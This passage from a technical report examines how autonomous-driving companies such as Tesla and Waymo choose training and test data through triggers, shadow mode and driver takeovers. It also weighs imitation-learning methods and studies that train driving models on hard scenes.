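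With this method, no one has to guess in advance which cut-ins will be hard to predict, and no one has to label them by hand, because the car observes what happens next. But the car relies on its own perception to check the outcome, so a motorcycle that the cameras miss won't activate the trigger, just as an undetected deer won't activate an animal trigger. The outcome also depends on the human driver. If the Tesla's driver speeds up to close the gap and the other car stays in its lane, the log records a false alarm, even if the network was right that the other driver wanted to move over.

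### The 221 triggers of 2021

Other triggers search for one particular thing, such as stop signs partly hidden by foliage, an example Karpathy gave in 2020. Tesla's engineers searched for more of these signs and found tens of thousands of new examples, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*.

Karpathy gave a fuller account in June 2021, in a conference talk about a network that estimates the distance, speed and acceleration of surrounding objects from video alone. By then the fleet was running 221 hand-written triggers, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*. Some fired when two cameras gave conflicting readings of an object, or when camera and radar readings conflicted. Others detected situations that might need special care, and TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) mentions tunnel entrances and exits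 and cars with objects on top.

The team trained the network on an initial dataset and deployed it in shadow mode. The cars compared its output with the older network's output, the radar and the driver's behavior, and the triggers picked out clips to upload. Much larger networks then labeled the clips offline, with help from radar data and human reviewers. These networks could run a video forward and backward, so they could keep track of a car that disappeared into a cloud of dust and came out again. Engineers corrected the errors, added similar examples to the dataset and retrained the network. After seven rounds they had a million ten-second videos containing six billion labeled objects, 1.5 petabytes in all. According to Dynamically Typed, the engineers also turned wrong predictions into tests that show whether a later version repeats a known error.

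A disagreement between two sensors shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. *Tesla Vision*, a set of notes on the talk, lists several cases where the radar was at fault. Manhole covers could return a stronger signal than the car ahead, bridges could cause needless slowing, and the radar could lose track of a car that braked very hard. Karpathy said the radar had begun to "contribute noise", and Tesla had started shipping cars without it. Removing the radar may well have improved the driving, but a car without radar can't run the camera-radar comparison, which checked the cameras against a sensor that fails in different ways.

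An audience member asked whether Tesla could automate writing triggers. Karpathy doubted it because general triggers "will not correctly represent the error modes". He said a person has to "intuit" that tunnels are a challenge.

### A small classifier inside the driving network

Tesla's patent on trigger classifiers describes a faster way to write a trigger once someone has thought of it. Tesla first filed the invention, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), in September 2018, and the European Patent Office granted the patent on 28 May 2025. According to IP Author, the US application was still under examination in April 2026, after seven rounds of official responses.

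A driving network processes each image in layers. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer produces the final output, such as the positions of lane lines. The trigger classifier reads the features from an earlier layer. According to the patent, these contain more information about the scene than the final output does, and the car computes them anyway, so the classifier adds little computation. The classifier fits easily into the design that Tesla (2021) presented at its AI Day, in which one shared "backbone" computes features for many separate "heads", such as those for traffic lights and lanes. It is in effect one more head, but it does not influence the driving.

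In the simplest version, the classifier is a list of weights. If h is a list of 1,024 features and w a list of 1,024 weights, then

score = w · h + b,

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. Scores run from −1 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5, and any other conditions hold, the car uploads the images.

To build a trigger for tunnel exits, engineers collect about 100 to 1,000 labeled images, some with tunnel exits and some without. They run the images through a copy of the network that the cars use, record the features and train the trigger's classifier on those features. As at Rivian, they can then send the trigger to the cars without updating the driving software. A trigger for cobblestones could start collecting images within minutes. A car might hold as many as 100 classifiers and run 20 to 40 of them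 at a time.

People, or a more accurate network, then review the uploads and discard false alarms, but the images that the classifier rejected get no similar review. Karpathy acknowledges that a classifier built from so few examples may miss an object at an unfamiliar angle. As a remedy, he describes having the server tell every nearby car to upload, whatever the classifier's score, once enough cars have sent images from the same place. This could recover many missed views of a tire on a highway, but not a tire that every passing car misses. The training and validation data both come from these uploads, so they have the same gap.

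The patent's other settings also affect which events the car captures. In one version, the car keeps images that score above 0.5 as positive examples and those that score below −0.5 as negative ones. It drops the images in between, which are the ones the classifier was least sure about and might have taught the network the most. Another example limits a trigger to one capture every 30 minutes, and only after the car has been driving for at least 20 minutes. This reduces duplicates but excludes every event in the first 20 minutes of a drive. Trips shorter than that would contribute nothing, and the streets around a driver's home would enter the data mainly on the way back. These settings are illustrations in a patent, and Tesla may use quite different ones.

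No setting lets a classifier distinguish inputs that have the same features. If the network has learned to produce the same h for a pale trailer and a bright sky, any classifier that reads h will give them the same score.

### What Tesla has said since

A company may not use what it patents, but Elluswamy (2025) confirmed in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* that Tesla collects data with "explicit triggers or small neural networks targeting specific scenarios". Elluswamy also described "constantly evaluating what the model predicted versus what actually happened", which is the principle behind the cut-in example. The February 2026 talk adds two examples of interesting data, a school bus and a fire engine crossing the road. Neither talk gives the number of triggers or the share of driving that Tesla uploads.

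Since 2021, Tesla's driving software has changed to use one network. It takes in camera video, sound, navigation instructions and the car's own motion, and produces steering and acceleration directly. It can still output the positions of objects for debugging, but driving no longer requires an explicit list of them.

Tesla also uses its selection methods to build test sets. Elluswamy said that a random sample would be mostly "boring highway driving", and that the company instead builds a "balanced, fully covering eval set". A balanced set is a sensible way to compare two versions of FSD on difficult scenes, but like any triggered log, it can't give a failure rate per mile without weighting.

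### Errors that set off no trigger

Each comparison that Tesla has described exposes some errors and misses others.

| What the car compares | What a mismatch can reveal | When an error causes no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction and the later outcome | A missed cut-in or a false alarm | The car never detects the other vehicle |
| A new network and an older one | A mistake that only one of them makes | Both learned the same mistake |
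| Cameras and radar | A wrong distance or speed | Both miss the object |
| The network's choice and the driver's | Braking too late, or a bad path | The driver makes the same mistake |

Mistakes that the network shares with the driver are the most troublesome, because training on human driving tends to produce them. If most drivers roll slowly through a particular stop sign, a network that imitates them will too, and comparing it with the next driver who does so will show no mismatch. As the network gets better at imitating people, mismatches become rarer, whether or not those people drive well.

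The trigger can also fire because the driver was wrong. If the network would have stopped at the sign and the driver didn't, the car uploads a clip in which the human action is the mistake. A network trained to copy that action would get worse. To prevent that, someone has to notice the driver's error, or the training has to reward something other than imitation. Elluswamy mentioned both human actions and rewards as sources of the right answer.

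Another limitation of shadow mode is that the network's choices never affect what happens next. Suppose the network would steer half a degree to the left of the driver's line at 67 miles per hour. If it were in control and never corrected itself, the car would be about a meter off course after four seconds. In shadow mode the driver keeps the car centered, so the network starts each frame from a good position and the logged difference stays at half a degree, perhaps too small to fire a trigger. Other road users also respond to the driver, not the network. If the network would have pulled out in front of a truck, the log can't show whether the truck would have slowed down.

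Elluswamy warned in 2025 that a network can look excellent when engineers compare its output with recordings and still not drive well. Tesla's solution is a second network that simulates the cameras' view and updates it as the driving network steers and brakes. Engineers use it to replay old failures. In one, FSD drove too close to a pedestrian walking a dog and the human driver intervened. A newer version steers wider in the replay. Engineers can also alter a recording so that, for example, a car that stayed in its lane now cuts in.

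The simulator lets a mistake play out, which shadow mode cannot do, and it can create situations that the fleet has never recorded. But engineers still choose which old failures to replay, which new hazards to add, and which details a replay has to get right. The simulated street with the pedestrian lacked a stop sign that was in the original, and Elluswamy said this was not the important detail. That is fair when testing how the car passes pedestrians, but the same replay could not test whether the car obeys the sign. Tesla can observe the real consequences of FSD's decisions only when FSD is in control, and the driver's takeover then serves as another trigger.

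### Which clips people work on

Staff label only some of the uploaded clips. If a trigger saves half of all events of some kind, and staff label one in fifty of those, such an event has a 1% chance (0.5 × 0.02) of ending up in the labeled data. Current and former employees have described how Tesla decides which clips get priority.

In July 2024, Business Insider interviewed more than a dozen Tesla insiders, all but one of them anonymously. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* summarizes their accounts. They said data annotators examined clips from Musk's cars meticulously, and several had worked specifically on routes around his companies' offices and a mansion he used to own. "It felt dishonest," one former employee said of the work on Musk's car. Three workers also described "VIP" queues for clips from drivers who were likely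 to post about Full Self-Driving online. Electrek's article includes no response from Tesla.

Some employees defended the VIP queues because these drivers push the system to its limits, which makes their clips useful. That may be true, but Electrek points out that Musk has often told people to watch such drivers' videos to see how good FSD is. If the accounts are accurate, those videos show FSD on routes that received extra training, so viewers elsewhere should expect worse performance.

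Reuters published a longer investigation in May 2026, which also disputes Tesla's crash statistics. It draws on interviews with nine former data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. Four former employees said managers often started projects in response to news reports or social-media posts. Tesla began a project on glare after a video showed sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch, which blinded a camera and shut down FSD. It started another project in response to reports of Teslas failing to stop at railroad crossings.

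This practice has some merit, because a customer's video is a trigger outside the car and can expose a failure that every trigger inside the car missed. But it favors failures that are easy to film and embarrassing to the company. Speeding is common and unsurprising, and it is about the easiest failure to write a trigger for, since a rule only has to compare the car's speed with the posted limit. Five employees said that clips regularly showed speeding, and one labeler reported a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. The data existed, but engineers and managers treated speeding as a low priority and chose to work on other things.

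The largest shift of attention the employees described was toward Austin, Texas, where Tesla launched a robotaxi service in June 2025. Tesla filmed the small service area extensively for months beforehand, and labelers annotated its traffic lights, signs and other features. The labeling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly. One former employee said the cars had learned to operate in a restricted zone and added, "You can't get creative outside of that." Musk had promised a general system that needed no precise local maps, and Elluswamy said in October 2025 that Tesla's approach scales across locations. If the employees are right, a good record in Austin is weak evidence of how FSD would perform in a city without that preparation.

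Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions, so we don't have its explanation for these priorities. There may be a good one. For instance, any company would prepare carefully before putting driverless cars on public roads.

The former labelers can reliably describe what they worked on, and several described the same pattern, but they are less reliable on how often FSD fails. Seven said they wouldn't trust it to drive them, and one explained, "We have all seen it fail." But people who spend their days labeling clips selected by triggers will see far more failures per hour of driving than a customer does. Managers also controlled who saw which clips. A group in Palo Alto, informally called the "trauma team", handled near-misses with pedestrians, so most labelers saw few of those. Reuters didn't review the videos itself.

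The accounts also suggest that finding examples is only part of the problem. Elluswamy gave school buses and fire engines as examples of what Tesla collects. Former employees told Reuters that specific teams worked on school buses, yet FSD still struggled in recent months to stop for them and to avoid emergency vehicles. Tesla may collect these scenes because FSD handles them badly, and FSD may have been worse before, but a trigger and a dedicated team had not been enough to fix the failures.

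### Rare events and unknown ones

The main argument for triggers is the volume of data. The million clips of 2021 add up to ten million seconds of driving. The fleet now drives 500 years a day, so it covers that much in about 55 seconds. If each second took as much storage as it did in 2021, keeping one full day would require about 2.4 exabytes, nearly 1,600 times the entire 2021 dataset. Mobileye's *driving the long tail* argues that adding more of the same data is inefficient and that mining rare events from large fleets gives a network more useful examples. This is a company's opinion, but Mobileye competes with Tesla in driver assistance and has no obvious reason to favor it.

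The main objection concerns hazards that nobody has thought to write a trigger for and that cause no disagreement. Random clips could reveal the more common ones, but they are no substitute for triggers when events are rare. Suppose Tesla kept a million random ten-second clips a year, and FSD had an unsuspected failing that occurred once every ten hours of driving. The sample would contain about 280 examples, enough for reviewers to notice a pattern. If the failing occurred once every thousand hours, there would be about three, which reviewers could easily overlook.

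Tesla would need only modest resources, by its standards, to keep a random sample of a million clips. The clips would take up about as much storage as the 2021 dataset, and 300 labelers could watch them all once in a little over nine hours each, though annotating them would take much longer. Elluswamy objected to random samples because Tesla wouldn't want to "just be evaluating there", which leaves open whether the company keeps one as well.

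No public experiment isolates the effect of Tesla's triggers on FSD's competence. New versions can differ in data, design and amount of training at once. Former employees told Reuters that each update improved some behaviors and worsened others, and one said that the average distance between driver interventions "would go up and down like the stock market". Shifting data priorities are one of many possible causes.

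Tesla's early road results for the 2021 network don't settle the matter either. According to *Tesla Vision*, the older system had one crash per five million miles, while the new one had covered 1.7 million miles on Autopilot. At the old rate, that distance would produce about a third of a crash on average, so a network that was no safer would have had a 71% chance of covering it without a crash.

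A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical networks, one on triggered clips and one on the same number of random clips, then compare them on a fresh random sample of driving and a separate set of hard scenes. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) provides open-source software for the whole cycle, from selecting data to deploying a model, so a university could run a small version of this test. Without a fleet like Tesla's, though, the university would record few of the rare events for which triggers matter most.

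## Driver takeovers as the signal of failure

When a driver supervising an automated driving system takes control, the takeover triggers the car to record the moment. The company can then count takeovers per mile as a measure of safety, and it can train the next version of its software on what the driver did. Both uses depend on when people decide to take over, which varies between drivers.

### California's disengagement reports

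From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on public roads in California had to report takeovers, or "disengagements", to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, mainly covered cases where a failure of the technology was detected or where safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". Each year, companies reported the road type, cause and initiator of each event, and the miles each car had driven.

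In the second case, the company had to judge whether safety had required a takeover, and the rule gave no method for deciding. If a driver took over because the car was approaching a cyclist too fast, and the cyclist then turned off the road, one company might count the event and another might leave it out. Even the regulator's *Final Statement of Reasons* for California DMV's new regulations describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which doesn't match the rule's text.

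Waymo's figures suggest how much the definition of a takeover matters. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) counted every switch out of automated mode during 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019. They simulated what would have happened without each takeover and found 29 contacts with other road users, in fewer than 0.1% of cases, which implies over 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. In California in 2016, Waymo reported only 124 takeovers in 635,868 miles, or about one every 5,100 miles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. The roads and software differed, but the definition probably explains most of the gap, since Schwall and colleagues say that only "a tiny fraction" of takeovers concern safety.

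The other eight companies testing that year reported 2,454 disengagements in less than 5% of the state's test miles, a rate more than 370 times Waymo's. Waymo's software may well have been far better, but the rates also depend on the roads, the drivers and what each company counted as a disengagement, and these effects can't be separated using the reports. The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits and systems that need constant supervision, such as FSD.

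### One car, two drivers

Suppose a car gets into 20 worrying situations every 1,000 miles. A watchful driver takes over in half of them, or ten times, and a relaxed driver takes over in a tenth, or twice. The same software therefore looks five times worse with the watchful driver. A company that wants a low takeover rate has a reason to prefer the relaxed driver, who is more likely to react too late.

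The takeover rate can also change over time even if the software doesn't. If drivers come to trust the car, they will take over less often. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily mean a robot has improved if failures increase.

The company could use weighting to correct for differences between drivers if it knew each driver's inclusion probability, but the takeover log doesn't record the situations a driver lets pass. Besides reviewing a random baseline, the company could assign drivers to cars and routes at random. That would show how much of the difference in takeover rates comes from the drivers, but not how many situations they all let pass.

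### What would have happened otherwise

A recording of a takeover doesn't show what the car would have done otherwise. The driver may have prevented a crash or interrupted a maneuver that would have worked. If the car crashes anyway, analysts can use a convention to decide whether to count the crash. Tesla, for example, counts crashes in which its system was on within five seconds of impact. If there is no crash, analysts can only estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

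Schwall and colleagues did this by simulation. They started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, fed the recorded sensor data to the software, and calculated the path the car would have taken over the next few seconds. They checked whether this path overlapped the recorded path of any other road user.

An overlap between the car's simulated path and another road user's recorded path didn't prove the two would have collided, because the other person might have reacted differently without the takeover. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the driver takes over and keeps going. The vehicle behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car slows down and the vehicle behind, still following its recorded path, drives through it. Whenever paths overlapped, the team replaced the other road user's recorded movement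 with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the two still touched, the team counted a simulated contact and estimated its severity.

The table compares these with the actual contacts, which include some from 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
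| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo, which a test driver can do little to prevent. Test drivers apparently did stop cars from turning into traffic. The crash record of a supervised fleet therefore consists largely of crashes that supervision can't prevent. Five of the eight most serious events, those severe enough to set off an airbag, happened only in simulation.

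The simulated count is uncertain, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Real people differ in how quickly they react, and some aren't looking, but for simplicity the model gave one fixed response to each situation. Waymo calibrated it partly on near-crashes from naturalistic driving, and near-crashes overrepresent people who reacted in time. Even a small error rate matters because there were so many takeovers. If the simulation wrongly predicted no contact in one of every thousand takeovers, it would have missed at least 29 contacts, and the true number would be about twice the published one.

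Waymo also ran each simulation with the software the car was using at the time. Newer software would probably have done better, but Waymo had improved it using the same takeovers, so the result would have been misleading.

### What California requires now

The DMV published a draft of new regulations in April 2025 and revised it in December 2025 and January 2026. It adopted the final version on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. During this process, it accepted commenters' proposal to drop disengagement reports, which it now says "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

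California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report monthly on each time a test driver takes over in response to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The requirement applies "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't omit an event because its simulation showed no crash. It begins 120 days after the regulations take effect.

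The company still has to decide what a malfunction is. If the software works as designed but pulls into too small a gap, and the driver takes over, the definition might cover this case because it includes "degraded" performance. But the DMV says it wants to exclude takeovers that reflect "conservative safety practices", so a cautious takeover that prevented a crash could go unreported. Companies also have a stake in the count, because they must submit it when they apply to test without a driver, after at least 50,000 supervised miles for most vehicles.

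The regulations add a braking trigger similar to those in the naturalistic studies. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, a company must report any event in which the automated system slows the car by 3 meters per second or more while braking at over 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second. This threshold is about 0.5 g, lower than the 0.65 g braking trigger in SHRP 2. The company must also state what the system was braking for, including "no recognized object", so the reports should reveal needless braking. But if the car fails to see a pedestrian and the driver brakes, there is no braking event to report, because the automated system didn't brake. The DMV will learn of the incident only if the company classifies it as a system failure.

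### Learning from corrections

Engineers can use a takeover for training even if they don't know whether it prevented a crash, because it records what a person did in a situation the software caused. Recordings of good human driving contain few such situations. A network trained only on those recordings can drift slightly, encounter a view unlike any in its training data, and make a larger mistake. If it errs with a small probability at each step and never recovers, its expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

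Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger, to fix this:

1. Train a network on an expert's driving.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the network and repeat.

If the expert can recover quickly from a single mistake, the expected number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. The original method needs no trigger because the expert labels every situation. But this is awkward for human experts, who must give the right steering angle while the car does not respond to their steering.

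HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019) lets the human expert take over instead. The expert watches, takes control when the car seems to be heading for trouble, and hands it back once the car is safe. Only the expert's recovery driving enters the new training data. This is more natural for the expert, but it makes their judgment a trigger, so problems they miss or tolerate add nothing to the data.

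Spencer and colleagues (2020) also learn from the times when the human does nothing. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, trains a function Q(s, a) that estimates the cost of taking action a in situation s. It uses a threshold B for what counts as good enough, and each part of a drive gives it a different condition to satisfy:

- While nobody intervenes, the car's actions were acceptable, so Q(s, a) should be at most B.
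- Just before a takeover, the car's actions were not acceptable, so Q(s, a) should be above B.
- During a takeover, the human's action should have a lower cost than any alternative.

This uses much more of each drive, because most driving is uninterrupted. It also treats the absence of a takeover as approval. In the example of the two drivers, the watchful one lets ten worrying situations pass per 1,000 miles and the relaxed one lets 18 pass, and the method would treat all of them as acceptable driving. A failure that sets off no trigger is normally missing from the training data, but here it becomes an example of what the car should do.

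### When silence isn't approval

People don't always take over when they should. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) reports pilot experiments in which operators monitored a conversation between a person and a machine and were told to take over if it was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suggested that the operators were unused to the system and reluctant to interrupt. A driver whose car is heading for a wall has a stronger reason to act than these operators did, but a driver whose car is following another a little too closely may also not take over.

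Timing is another problem. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that people react late and that average drivers don't intervene consistently. At 67 mph, a car travels another 30 meters after its mistake if the driver takes a second to react. Engineers have to choose how much of the driving before a takeover to mark as bad, and if they choose too little, the mistake itself counts as approved.

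The corrections aren't always good either. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in controlling robots supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The researchers used a reference measure of action quality to compare each correction with the action the robot had been about to take. The human's action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so the researchers treat corrections as a soft guide. People have far more practice at driving than at controlling robot arms, so a similar test for drivers would be useful.

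One remedy is to predict when and how a person will intervene, as *MILE* (2025) does, so that engineers need not treat every period without an intervention as equally informative. In a study with ten participants and a real robot, *MILE* predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. But the participants intervened 30 to 40% of the time, and a model of test drivers who take over once in hundreds of miles would have far fewer interventions to learn from.

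*Physical AI* recommends recording the action the software proposed separately from the action the human took, and counting any task finished after an intervention as assisted.

### Takeovers in a simulator

In a simulator, a program can replace the human supervisor, and the car can be allowed to crash. *RoG-DAgger*, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, does both. It trains SimLingo, a model that drives by camera, with an expert program as the supervisor. The expert gets the positions of surrounding road users directly from the CARLA simulator, although the team limited it to those in SimLingo's view.

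The team collected data in two runs. In one, the expert took over only after a crash or other infraction. In the other, it took over shortly before a predicted collision. The runs had to be separate because early takeovers prevent the failures that the first run was meant to record. A company testing on real roads can't let its cars crash, so it gets only the second kind of data.

In the second run, whenever the expert predicts a collision, it first simulates emergency braking. If that would avoid the collision, the learner stays in control. Otherwise, the expert searches for a way around by shifting the planned path sideways in 20-centimeter steps. It takes over if the time to collision under emergency braking is below 1 second. If that time is between 1 and 1.5 seconds, it takes over only if it has found a workable path in two of four consecutive frames.

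| Trigger | What the recorder keeps | Share of new data |
|---|---|---|
| Infraction | 2 seconds before the takeover and 2 after | 51.2% (collisions alone: 43.9%) |
| Predicted collision | 2 seconds after | 28.5% |
| Restart, after about 10 seconds stuck | 4 seconds after | 20.3% |

The learner's own actions before a crash are no use as examples, so the team asked the expert afterwards what it would have done at each moment. But according to the team's motion model, 19% of the expert's plans for the last two seconds before a collision would still have led to one.

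The team also tested four triggers on the same recorded drives, 276 of which ended in a collision. Its own trigger first fired within two seconds of the collision in 180 of these, too early in 40 and never in 56. A trigger based on steering disagreement between the learner and the expert missed two collisions but fired too early in 235. It also fired in 618 of the 699 drives without a collision, while the team's trigger fired in 204. Shadow mode relies on similar disagreements, and these results suggest that many of them have little to do with danger.

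The 56 misses mostly reflect the expert's own limitations. One common case was a collision with an open car door, which stuck out beyond the box the simulator uses to represent a vehicle. The infraction trigger caught these collisions because it doesn't rely on prediction.

Waiting as long as possible before taking over produces informative data, but it leaves little room for error. When the team delayed the expert by 0.3 seconds, collisions with the road user that had set off the trigger rose from 11.1% to 28.0%. A human test driver can't safely wait that long and has to take over earlier, when it is less clear that anything would have gone wrong.

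The model also seems to learn less from early takeovers. The team built a comparison system that added two earlier-firing triggers to the restart trigger. It collected about three times as much data, but its model succeeded on only 67.4% of routes in Bench2Drive, a set of short simulated drives, compared with 73.3% for *RoG-DAgger*. Giving the comparison system the better expert didn't improve its driving score. The team suspects that the frequent takeovers kept the learner out of the critical situations it most needed to see.

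Further Bench2Drive tests show what parts of the data contributed.

| Training data | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new data | 65.2% |
| All new data | 73.3% |
| All triggers, cut to the size of the set without the predicted-collision run | 71.8% |
| Without the predicted-collision run | 65.6% |
| Without the predicted-collision run, trained for longer | 66.7% |
| Without the seconds before infractions | 67.7% |

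Removing the predicted-collision run eliminated nearly all of the improvement, and the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the loss. The infraction recordings therefore did little without that run, but they did contribute, since removing the seconds before each infraction lowered the score by 5.6 points. These comparisons are rough because the team trained only one model for each reduced dataset. The predicted-collision run also included some restart recordings, and the team never removed only the infraction trigger or only the restart trigger.

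The full method also raised the driving score on much longer routes from 22 to 45 out of 100, and the success rate in unfamiliar situations from 55% to 63%. But its combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7 on one group of unfamiliar scenes, meant to test whether harmless oddities confuse the model. The team thinks the model became too cautious around unusually placed construction sites and ran out of time. Over 70% of the new data came from actual or predicted collisions, which would teach a model much more about when to brake or swerve than about when it could safely keep going.

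## Training driving models on hard scenes

Two Waymo studies from 2022 tested more directly whether training on dangerous scenes makes models worse at ordinary driving. The researchers trained driving models on scene sets of varying difficulty, then tested each model on both random driving and hard scenes. The studies are dated, and their models used the positions of surrounding road users, not camera video. But later experiments mostly test on hard or hand-picked scenes, so the Waymo results are still among the clearest evidence of how a skewed training set affects ordinary driving.

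### Scoring difficulty by simulation

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) started with more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over five million ten-second segments. In a random subset, about half the segments contained no other moving road user. Another quarter contained some, but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

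To find the difficult segments, the team reused results from Waymo's routine testing, in which engineers run new planners (the software that decides where the car goes) through recorded scenes in a simulator. They labeled a segment 1 if the planner caused a collision or near miss and 0 if it didn't. They then trained a small network to predict this label from a numerical summary of the road layout, the other road users' movements and the Waymo car's own path. The training data had 5,600 segments labeled 1 and 80,000 labeled 0. Collisions and near misses are far rarer than that in practice, so the network's scores, which run from 0 to 1, rank segments by difficulty but are not probabilities.

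This score can flag a segment where nothing happened on the road, because a different planner might have hit something there. A hard-braking trigger would miss that segment. But a scene that all the test planners handled safely will look easy, even if a new model would fail there. The team reduced this problem by using several planners in different areas.

### Results on ordinary and hard scenes

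Bronstein and colleagues sorted the segments by score into ten equal buckets and trained a driving model on different mixtures of the buckets. The model learned partly by copying recorded actions and partly by adversarial imitation. In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to tell the model's driving from the recorded driving, while the model learns to make the two indistinguishable.

Three of the tilted mixtures each used a tenth of the data. One contained only examples from the hardest bucket. The "uniform" mixture sampled each bucket in proportion to the range of scores it covered, so about 57% of the examples came from the hardest bucket. The "gradual" mixture started with equal shares from each bucket and raised the hardest bucket's share to about 35% by the end of training.

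The table shows results on 20,000 random segments, averaged over ten training runs. A failure is a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Distance covered, relative to the recorded drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest 10% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest 10% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
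| Uniform | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |

Ten times as much random data made no detectable difference. All three 10% mixtures weighted toward difficult scenes reduced collisions, even though most of the test segments were easy. The differences among those three are too small to rank them.

On the hardest tenth of the test segments, the hardest-only and uniform mixtures had much lower collision rates than the random 10%. On the easier segments they did the same or worse, and were especially likely to leave the road or the route. The gradual mixture gained less on hard scenes but kept its performance on easy ones. A mixture of the hardest and easiest buckets did the same, with a failure rate of 2.94%, but used twice as much data.

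Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, applied the same difficulty scoring to driving in San Francisco. They compared training on 6.4 million ordinary segments with training on the hardest 10% (400,000 segments) and the hardest 1% (40,000) of a separate collection. They also tried several learning methods. "Combined" in the table means imitation plus reinforcement learning, which penalizes the model for getting too close to other objects or the road edge. A failure is a collision or leaving the road.

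| Method | Training data | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, random scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | All | 9.74% | 4.35% | 99.0% |
| Plain imitation | Hardest 10% | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Plain imitation | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | All | 7.28% | 2.48% | 99.6% |
| Adversarial imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
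| Adversarial imitation | Hardest 1% | 4.24% | 3.79% | 93.1% |
| Combined | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95.3% |
| Combined | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |
| Combined | Hardest 1% | 3.61% | 3.38% | 75.0% |

Training on the hardest 10% reduced failures on the hardest scenes by 30 to 42%, depending on the method. On random scenes, the reduction was about 16% for two methods and almost nothing for adversarial imitation. Training on the hardest 1% was worse than on the hardest 10% in every case, although the difference for adversarial imitation on the hardest scenes was negligible. The 1% set was also ten times smaller, so the study can't show whether the problem was too much difficulty or too little data.

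Some of the safety improvement may come from the car driving less far, which gives it fewer chances to hit something. The combined method covered 95% of the recorded distance when trained on all the data and 88% when trained on the hardest 10%, although the distances varied a lot between training runs. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a large loss of safety.

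The other road users in these simulations replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the model. Bronstein and colleagues reran part of their test in busier scenes with vehicles that could react. The collision rate was 1.47% with the random 10% and 1.16% with the uniform mixture, almost the same gap as before.

The definition of "hard" is a more serious limitation, because both studies used the same kind of score to select the training scenes and the hard test scenes. Dangerous scenes with low scores would be scarce in the tilted training sets and absent from the hard test. They could appear in the random test only if they were fairly common.

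### Data selection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies data selection to end-to-end models, which map sensor data directly to a driving path. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for a shift "from data quantity to data value". *AXE* (2026), a report on a driving competition entry, describes selecting 1,400 clips from a pool of 9,924. The team chose some by attributes such as hard braking, some by tags from a vision-language model, and some by position in a learned feature space.

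Difficulty is a useful guide for choosing training clips only if the team measures it well. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) started with a model trained on 1,000 clips and added clips from a pool of 31,539. They scored each model out of 100 on a combination of nine measures, such as staying on the road and avoiding collisions. The original model scored 72.0.

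| How the team chose 4,000 more clips | Score |
|---|---|
| Most uncertain predictions | 73.5 |
| At random | 80.4 |
| Most varied | 83.6 |
| MOSAIC, the team's method | 84.3 |

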